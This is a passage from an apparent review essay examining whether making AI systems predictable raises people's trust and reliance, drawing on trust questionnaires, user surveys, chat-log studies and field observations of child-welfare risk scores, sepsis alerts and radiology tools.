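Inconsistency is therefore a useful but incomplete warning sign. Imagine that a chatbot gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and that 7 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones contradict themselves. A user who rejects every contradictory answer follows 81, of which 18 are wrong, so her error rate is 22% instead of 30%. Suppose that developers then remove the contradictions without correcting any of the answers. She follows all 100, and her error rate returns to 30%. She relies more on the chatbot because it is more consistent, but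 it is no more accurate, so her reliance is less appropriate.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a video could make people more alert to contradictions. They made three versions, each under five minutes long, one presenting language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. The machine version explained how the models generate text. In an experiment with 604 people, those who had watched it were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

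A general account of how language models work can therefore change how people respond to an answer, even though it doesn't let them predict the model's next one. People who think of a chatbot as a machine that produces likely text may see a contradiction as a malfunction, while others may assume the chatbot knows what it means. The video made people more selective about contradictory answers, but a wrong answer can also be consistent, which leaves them no contradiction to notice.

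## Questionnaires and surveys on predictability and trust

Most of the experiments on explanations measured trust by asking people about it. Some trust questionnaires include a question on whether the system is predictable, so a person who comes to find a system more predictable will get a higher trust score on them, even if nothing else about her attitude has changed.

### What trust questionnaires ask

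In 2000, Jian and colleagues published one of the most widely used trust scales. According to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), they were the first to derive a questionnaire on trust in machines from data. It has 12 items, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", and none is about predictability or consistency.

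Madsen and Gregor's scale, from the same year, has 25 items in five groups: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Two reliability items are about consistency. One is that the system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times. An understandability item begins "I know what will happen the next time I use the system".

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues reviewed these and other scales and recommended an eight-item scale for research on explanations. One item is that the tool's outputs "are very predictable". Others are about whether it works well, gives right answers, works quickly and outperforms a novice. They adapted most of the items from a four-item scale that Cahour and Forzy developed in 2009 while studying how people learn to use cruise control. They also reviewed Merritt's six-item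 scale from 2011, which includes an item about relying on the system to behave in consistent ways.

| Scale | Number of items | Items on predictability or consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | 0 |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | 3 |
| Cahour and Forzy | 4 | 1 |
| Merritt | 6 | 1 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | 1 |

Two experiments can therefore both report an effect on "trust" even if only one counted predictability as part of it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that their scale is sound because its items overlap with those of older scales, including Jian's. But Jian's scale has no item on predictability, so its good record is no evidence that Hoffman's predictability item belongs in a measure of trust.

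Researchers also disagree about what a question on predictability measures. *EXMOS* (2024), a study of explanations for people who help steer a machine-learning model, used four of Madsen and Gregor's items to measure understanding and Cahour and Forzy's four to measure trust. It counted participants' belief that they knew what would happen next time as understanding, but their belief that the system's actions were predictable as trust. Someone who felt better able to anticipate the system would probably have given higher ratings on both, and that alone would have made the two scores rise together.

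### How one item can raise a trust score

Suppose a woman rates a system from 1 to 5 on eight items, one of which is about predictability. She gives it 2 for predictability and 3 for everything else. After reading an explanation, she raises her predictability rating to 4 and leaves the others as they were. Her average trust scores are

before: (7 × 3 + 2) / 8 = 2.875

after: (7 × 3 + 4) / 8 = 3.125

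Her trust score has risen by 0.25 points, although she is as wary of the system as before and no more confident that it works. If everyone responded as she did and scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect would be about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the rise in stated confidence in the first apartment experiment.

The same overlap affects correlations. Imagine a scale with k items whose ratings vary equally and are completely unrelated to each other. The correlation between any one item and the total score is then

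1 / √k

If the items on a trust scale are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each item still correlates with the total score because the total includes it. This correlation is 0.35 for eight items, 0.5 for four and 0.58 for three. A researcher who compared predictability ratings with total trust on the eight-item scale would find a moderate correlation even if predictability were unrelated to the other seven items.

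On real scales the items are related, so the overlap accounts for less of the correlation between the predictability item and the total score. If every pair of items has a correlation of 0.5, the predictability item has a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the other seven items and 0.75 with the full eight-item score, so the overlap adds 0.09.

A predictability item matters more on short trust scales. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) had eight experienced strategy-game players study diagrams that explained a game-playing agent's behaviour. The players then rated their trust from 1 to 5 on three statements, labelled "confident", "predictable" and "reliable". The averages were 4.38, 4.00 and 4.75, which the paper describes as a strong level of trust.

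"Predictable" meant that the players felt they could anticipate the agent's next moves, "confident" that they expected it to act in line with the explanations, and "reliable" that the explanations were consistent with its strategies. All three statements are therefore about whether the agent does what the explanations suggest, not whether it plays well or whether the players would want it on their side. An agent could score 5 on all three and still lose every game, as long as it played the way the diagrams implied.

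The players also answered 8 of 8 questions correctly on a short prediction test with the diagrams, and 4 of 8 without them. Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory because there were so few participants. But even a much larger study with these three statements could not show that people trust an agent more when they can predict it, because the trust score would mostly measure how predictable people found the agent.

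### If predictability is part of trust

One reply is that the predictability item belongs in a trust scale. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna treated predictability as a component of trust between partners, and Lee and See listed it among the possible bases of trust in a machine. If they are right, a scale without it leaves out part of trust, and the woman in the example really does trust the system slightly more.

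Trust can reasonably be defined to include predictability, but then making a system seem more predictable raises trust by definition. Experiments are still needed to learn whether seeming more predictable also changes other parts of trust, such as how wary people are or how strongly they expect the system to be right.

Researchers can answer that question with data they already have, by calculating the trust score with and without the predictability item. If the effect disappears without the item, the only part of people's trust that changed was their sense of predictability. Researchers can also report each item separately, as Madumal and colleagues did in the StarCraft experiment.

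Researchers can also measure reliance, which has no questionnaire items that could overlap with predictability. An experiment that finds an effect on both reliance and the shortened trust score would be much more convincing than one that finds an effect only on the full score.

Removing the item doesn't solve every problem, because people's general impression of a system can affect all their ratings of it. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) found signs of this in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, using a questionnaire adapted from one on trust in managers. Participants worked with a simulated robot that inspected buildings and advised them whether to put on protective gear, then rated its ability, benevolence and integrity. One of the three integrity statements was that the robot's actions and behaviours "are not very consistent", and agreeing with it lowered the integrity score.

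The researchers had scripted the robot's advice, so people with the same version of the robot got different results only because of their own choices. In one study of 199 people, those who made more correct choices still rated the robot higher. After accounting for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice, 10 percentage points more correct choices were associated with ratings about 0.2 points higher for integrity and 0.3 points higher for benevolence, on a scale from 1 to 7. More attentive people may have both chosen better and noticed more of the robot's merits. But if doing well makes people think better of a robot in general, they may rate it as both more consistent and more trustworthy without either belief causing the other.

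### Feeling able to predict a system

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures how predictable people think a system is separately from how much they trust it, so that researchers can compare the two. It has six items, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," each rated from 1 to 7.

In one study, 200 people were shown a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. The program made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 of its outputs, half of them wrong, and predicted its outputs for new sentences. They then rated how predictable it was and how much they trusted it.

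People who thought the program was more predictable trusted it more (r = 0.558), but they weren't noticeably better at predicting it (r = 0.050). With 200 people, the second correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so a strong relationship is very unlikely.

Some participants used versions of the program with random noise in the word scores. They predicted its outputs significantly worse than people with the regular version, but their ratings of its predictability and their trust in it were not significantly lower. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people could judge the mood of a review for themselves and mistook this for knowing what the program would do. In an earlier test, a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, so participants could not rely on their own opinions. Their ratings did vary with how predictable the system was.

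In a further analysis that took several ratings into account at once, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately, while people who found it more predictable did slightly better. Those with higher trust may have done worse because they expected the program to be right, and it often wasn't. However, the trust questionnaire may not have measured a single attitude. Only an estimated 10% of the variation in total trust scores came from something all the items share, compared with 71% for perceived predictability.

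The format of the explanations also made a difference. People who saw the important words highlighted found the program more predictable than people who saw the same information in a bar chart, but they trusted it less when the analysis held perceived predictability constant. This negative effect could appear even if highlighting left trust itself unchanged. People who find a program more predictable usually trust it more, so unchanged trust would be lower than expected for a group that found the program more predictable. The result is still evidence that a rise in perceived predictability doesn't always come with the usual rise in trust.

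People don't necessarily want a system to be as predictable as possible. While developing the questionnaire, the researchers asked 20 people what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. One answered, "If it's too predictable then I wonder what the point of having it is", and thought an AI should be just unpredictable enough. That preference makes sense for a chatbot that suggests story ideas, but probably not for one that checks doses of medicine.

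### Students' trust in ChatGPT

Surveys of everyday AI users can cover systems that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of whom studied computer science, and interviewed four of them. The students rated their overall trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. They rated seven of its attributes, including predictability, in separate questions, so the predictability ratings were not part of the trust score.

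The table shows each attribute's correlation with trust and its coefficient in a regression that included all seven attributes. The coefficient estimates how much trust differs between students who are one point apart on that attribute but have the same scores on the other six. "Risk" is scored so that a higher number means fewer ethical concerns.

| Attribute | Correlation with trust | Regression coefficient | p-value in the regression |
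|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.551 | 0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Transparency | 0.443 | 0.15 | 0.123 |
| Ease of use | 0.437 | 0.12 | 0.311 |
| Risk | 0.436 | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| Predictability | 0.286 | 0.03 | 0.755 |
| Reputation | 0.230 | −0.01 | 0.954 |
| Human-likeness | 0.135 | −0.01 | 0.933 |

Predictability had only the fifth-strongest correlation with trust, and it made almost no difference once the other attributes were taken into account. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that predictability is among the attributes that matter most.

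Predictability could still affect trust indirectly. Students who found ChatGPT more predictable also tended to think it had more expertise. They may have judged its expertise partly by its consistency, much as operators in the dairy experiments seem to have treated erratic pumps as incompetent. If so, a regression that holds expertise constant would hide this indirect effect. But the regression would give the same result if only expertise affected trust and predictability were merely correlated with expertise.

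The interviews suggest that students meant different things by predictability. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, said of ChatGPT, "If it's more predictable, you're able to trust it more." Ishaan, a postgraduate, called it predictable when he could expect a certain quality of output, which is closer to knowing when it will be right than knowing what it will write. Ella, who studied modern languages, grew more critical of ChatGPT partly because it kept using the same sentence structures and she had learned to predict its style.

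Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than other students did (3.43 compared with 2.85) and rated it more predictable. Learning how it behaves may have led them to trust it, or they may have used it more because they already trusted it. Students who lost trust in it may also have started using it less. Because each student was surveyed only once, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

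Surveying the same students again would help. If those who found ChatGPT more predictable in October trusted it more by December than others who had started with the same level of trust, it would be more plausible that predictability came first. Something else, such as a run of good answers, could still have caused both the higher predictability ratings and the later trust. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly within a study, because it changes as people gain experience.

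### What users say would lower their trust

A survey can also describe a system's behaviour and ask people how they would react. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, did this with 299 American users of language models, whose ages and sexes matched those of the US population. They presented three rules for a model that comes across information that conflicts with what it has learned:

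- It should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
- It should change its answer more when the new information brings it closer to the truth.
- If its answer is already correct, it should keep it.

Participants read a description and an example of each rule. They then rated how far they agreed with the rule, whether they would trust a model less if it broke the rule, and whether they would use it less. For each of the three rules, the average rating on each question was above the midpoint of the scale, as were more than half of the individual ratings.

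These rules describe what people think a model should do, which may differ from what they predict it will do. A user may believe that a chatbot should ignore unreliable websites but still expect it to rely on them, in which case her prediction is correct when the chatbot breaks her rule. A model that breaks any of these rules is also worse at finding the truth, so participants may have been objecting to its inaccuracy. The survey is therefore weak evidence about predictability, although it suggests that people have standards for how a model reaches an answer.

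People also might not do what they said. The participants hadn't seen a model break a rule, and saying they would stop using it committed them to nothing. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the models followed the first two rules little better than chance. Many participants were therefore probably already using models that break these rules. They may not have noticed, since a user who sees only the final answer can't easily tell how much weight the model gave to each source.

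The field experiment with the parenting chatbot is better evidence on this point, because it recorded what parents did after they had seen real mistakes.

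## Observation of people who work with deployed systems

People who use a system in their jobs have often had months or years to learn how it behaves, far longer than the participants in any of the experiments. Their mistakes also have consequences, such as a child left in danger or a patient treated too late. But their employers usually chose the system and set rules for its use, so how workers use it may be weak evidence of whether they trust it.

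### Betting on a family's risk score

Since 2016, staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each report of possible abuse or neglect, it uses public records to calculate a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home. Staff see the score and decide whether to send someone to investigate.

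For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. The county had told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the scores they wanted. Staff described learning about it by betting on a family's score before running the tool, and they sometimes ran it with and without a particular relative to see what difference that person made.

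Kawakami and colleagues conclude that staff could often predict the score accurately. They based this judgement on interviews and observation, not a simulation test, but they could compare what staff believed about the tool with the county's published documentation.

| What staff thought raised the score | What the tool did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about the family | Raised the score |
| Contact with public services | Used some health and juvenile probation records, but no longer used welfare records |
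| More people named in the report | Raised the score for more parents, victims or alleged perpetrators, but lowered it for more children |
| Younger victims | Raised the score |

A guessing game can teach people to predict a system's output, much as feedback taught people to predict the photograph model. But it doesn't teach them which cases the system gets wrong. When a screener correctly guesses that the tool will show 17, she learns that she can predict the tool but doesn't learn whether the child is in danger.

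She may also guess correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose she expects a high score because a family receives welfare payments, which the tool doesn't use. If families on welfare tend to have more of the records that the tool does use, she will often be right, and the game will strengthen her mistaken belief. She will discover the mistake only when she meets a family that receives welfare but has few of those records.

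Staff still could not make sense of some scores. One supervisor ran the tool several times on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. Experiences like this led some staff to consider the tool unreliable and contributed to their distrust, as we would expect if unpredictability lowers trust.

But staff also distrusted the tool because of things they could predict. They knew that repeated reports raised the score, and that parents in custody disputes sometimes keep reporting each other, so they expected scores in these cases to be too high and often overrode them. Several also objected that the tool predicted removal over the next two years, while their job was to decide whether a child was safe now, and getting better at predicting the score would not resolve that objection.

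### Agreeing with a score to avoid trouble

The county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the highest scores. Some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement, because they did not want managers to accuse them of ignoring the tool. In those cases staff relied on the tool without trusting it, and a researcher could not tell this from a record of their decisions alone.

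Interviews do not always reveal how much people rely on a system. One screener said the tool had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

Staff also believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than before. They had grown used to it and no longer expected their feedback to improve it. If their agreement did increase over the years, an analyst who saw only the decisions might conclude that experience had built trust, even though some staff had just stopped objecting.

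### When the tool displayed the wrong score

An earlier fault in the same tool let researchers see how staff responded to incorrect scores. For a time after its launch, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero instead of a larger number. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the scores and compare them with what staff had seen and decided. An "incorrect" score here is one that differs from what the model should have produced. Even a correctly calculated score could still be a poor estimate of the danger to a child.

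Staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a report that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, but they sent only 66% of these reports for investigation, and only 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

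One explanation is that staff could tell when a score was wrong. A screener who expected an 18 and saw a 12 would have had reason to doubt the score, so practice at predicting the tool's scores could have helped her catch the error. But she might instead have read the family's records, listened to the caller and made the same decision she would have made without a score. In that case too, her decisions would match the correct scores better than the displayed ones, because the correct scores came from the same records.

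Some of the results favour this second explanation. Among reports that should have been mandatory investigations, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the tool had underestimated the risk of removal by more than 12 points. They did not ignore the tool completely, since the share of these reports they investigated rose from 58% before its launch to 71% afterwards. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still see the correct records and had experience making these decisions without a score. Although the study is good evidence that people can avoid following wrong outputs, it is weak evidence that they do so by predicting the system.

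### Surprising scores in Colorado

The Allegheny staff mostly described their guessing games from memory, but researchers in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded one as it happened. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score, and instructed those teams to look at it only after their initial discussion.

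In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, and a colleague guessed 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the first caseworker decided to "stick with 8". In these guessing games, caseworkers consistently expected a long history to produce a high score.

Once the teams saw the actual score, they accepted it without question if it matched their opinion. Otherwise, they usually looked for a fault in the tool, for example that it gave too much weight to a family's past or did not account for the latest allegation. Some of these criticisms were correct, since the tool did not use the current report. But the caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and the tool did not use those either. People who blame the tool for each surprise have little opportunity to find out that they misunderstand how it works.

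Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. They also found no significant association between scores and decisions (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). But that estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation for a score 10 points higher. The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the regression that scores rarely changed decisions.

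The caseworkers found very high and very low scores informative, but dismissed those in the middle because they had to make a yes-or-no decision. A caseworker could therefore predict a middle score, such as 12, perfectly and still not find it useful.

### Trusting a sepsis alert without understanding it

Hospital staff have come to trust a system whose calculations they could not explain. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. The system alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. When the interviews began, it had been running for 11 months in the emergency department and 6 months in the other wards.

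None of the clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, but it had learned more complicated patterns from past patients. They said they had come to understand how the system behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients, and that an explanation of its reasoning in a particular case would not have changed their decisions.

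This trust may have grown out of prediction, but the interviews did not test whether clinicians could say which patients would trigger an alert. The clinicians also gave other reasons for their trust. Colleagues and heads of department had recommended the system, and the clinicians had read about how its developers tested it and could question the developers and ask for changes. They could also examine the patient, and there was usually something to check because, at their request, the system sent an alert only after a sign of organ trouble.

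Clinicians may want more explanation before they have used a system than after. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, researchers interviewed hospital staff before building a sepsis alert, and the staff wanted to know which factors went into its predictions. These staff and the clinicians who had used a system were different people at different institutions, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone's views changed.

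Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually receptive, because everyone they interviewed used the system in their daily work and adoption at the hospital was high. One affiliation on the paper is a company, Bayesian Health, which is another reason to want independent studies.

In Allegheny County, hotline staff who could often predict their tool's outputs distrusted it, while these clinicians trusted a system they could not explain. The two settings also differed in other ways that could affect trust. The clinicians could check an alert at the bedside, and the developers acted on their feedback. The hotline staff often felt that the county dismissed their feedback, and they disagreed with the tool's purpose. Neither study had a comparison group that used the same system under the same rules without learning to predict its outputs, so the effect of prediction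 can't be separated from the other differences.

### Radiologists who could not question the AI

Opacity was a greater obstacle for the radiologists in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). The researchers observed three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer or estimate the age of a patient's bones. In all three, the AI's output often differed from a radiologist's first opinion with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

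Only the lung cancer specialists regularly worked the AI's results into their final judgements. They had developed ways to question a result and relate it to their own findings, which took time they could barely spare. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought.

Surprising outputs therefore did not simply make radiologists stop using AI. When people can't tell why a system disagrees with them, they can dismiss it or give in to it without judging whether the result is right. A researcher who counted how often they followed the AI would mistake giving in for trust.

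The departments also had different tools and diagnosed different conditions, so effort may not be the only reason the lung specialists got more from theirs. And they learned to investigate a result after seeing it, which is not the same as predicting it.

### What chatbot users say after false answers

Most chatbot users are free to ignore the answers they get, so workplace rules are less of a problem in studies of everyday use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers. The survey included many open-ended questions. Five participants had never used a language model, which left 187 who could describe how they used one.

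About half (49%) said that their trust had not changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. But only 68% of users were sure that they had encountered a false answer, so the 49% may include people who had never noticed one. People with opposite attitudes could also report no change, such as someone who expected mistakes from the start and someone who isn't bothered by them.

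Some participants adjusted their trust to the task. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This is sensible, but it depends more on how serious a mistake would be than on any ability to predict one, because a user who checks every important answer does not need to know which are likely to be false.

At least two people seem to have lost trust because the survey itself showed them an example of a false answer. Apparently, neither had known that such errors occur. One wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure. Learning about a type of failure can therefore lower trust immediately, even in someone who has not learned to recognise it.

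The survey recruited people through a university, LinkedIn and email, and asked them to remember how their trust had changed. Their memories may be inaccurate, and some of their answers were inconsistent. For example, some said they always checked a model's output but also said they relied on its summaries without question.

### What chat logs leave out

Conversation logs record what people did at the time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, taken from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it.

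Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. They were slightly more likely to do so when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, but the wording of an answer generally predicted the user's next action poorly.

If catching a mistake made users warier, they should question more of the answers that follow. After questioning one answer, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next checkable one, but mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within conversations that had at least five checkable answers, the main estimate was close to zero, although correcting for the shortness of the conversations raised it to 7.6 points. There is thus little sign of a large change from one answer to the next. This is not a direct test of trust, because a user may stop asking questions after a satisfactory reply.

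A log can't show what a user believes. A user might ask "Are you sure?" because she trusts the chatbot to correct itself, and Biswas and Lin would count her as checking. Another might disbelieve the answer but move on to a different question, and they would count him as accepting. They would also count a third user as accepting if she looked the answer up elsewhere, found that it was right, and carried on.

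The sample also leaves out anyone who lost trust after reading an answer and closed the window, since they left no reply to classify. Their trust might have changed the most. The analysis examines conversations rather than tracking individuals over several months, so it cannot show whether people get better at predicting a chatbot's outputs with experience.

### When a familiar system changes

Laboratory studies of updates suggest that people can do worse with a more accurate system if it no longer makes errors where they expect them. Outside the laboratory, a change usually affects several things at once.

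The hospital's sepsis system replaced an older alert that followed a fixed rule based on a short list of symptoms and signs of organ trouble. In principle, clinicians could have worked out when the old alert would appear, but they could not work through the new model by hand. Yet every clinician Henry and colleagues interviewed preferred the new system, and many had found the old one frustrating because it raised so many false alarms and kept repeating them. They trusted the new system more. Its greater accuracy is a likely reason, though they could also have found its alerts easier to anticipate in practice.

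People may also fail to notice that a system has changed. In 2018, Allegheny County removed welfare records from its screening tool and added the type of allegation. When Kawakami and colleagues visited several years later, some staff still thought that welfare payments raised the score. One screener said that allegations had no effect, then added new allegations to a case, ran the tool again and saw the score go up. Both beliefs would have been correct for the original version. Staff may have learned them then and never revised them, or formed them later by mistake.

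When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model many users had been using, from ChatGPT's menu. After widespread complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that people had become unusually attached to particular models, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on in their work had been a mistake.

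Altman's post describes two different losses. Suppose one user had spent months refining instructions that made GPT-4o produce reports in the right format, and GPT-5 responded to them differently. She would have lost her ability to predict the output. Suppose another user enjoyed GPT-4o's warm tone and found GPT-5 cold. After a day, he might have been able to predict that its answers would be cold, and still have disliked them. A third user might have complained because GPT-5 did a particular task worse.

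The complaints cannot show how common each reason was, because people who were pleased with GPT-5 or adapted to it had less cause to post. Wanting a model back is also not the same as trusting its answers. The return of GPT-4o restored both its familiar behaviour and its tone, so users' relief does not show which of the two they had missed.

Following users over time could have shown whether they were uncomfortable with GPT-5 because they could no longer predict its responses or because they disliked its style. A user who had lost only predictability should have become more comfortable as she learned how the model responded, while one who disliked its style might have gone on disliking it. Researchers would have needed to test the same users' predictions and ask about their trust before the change, just after it and some weeks later.
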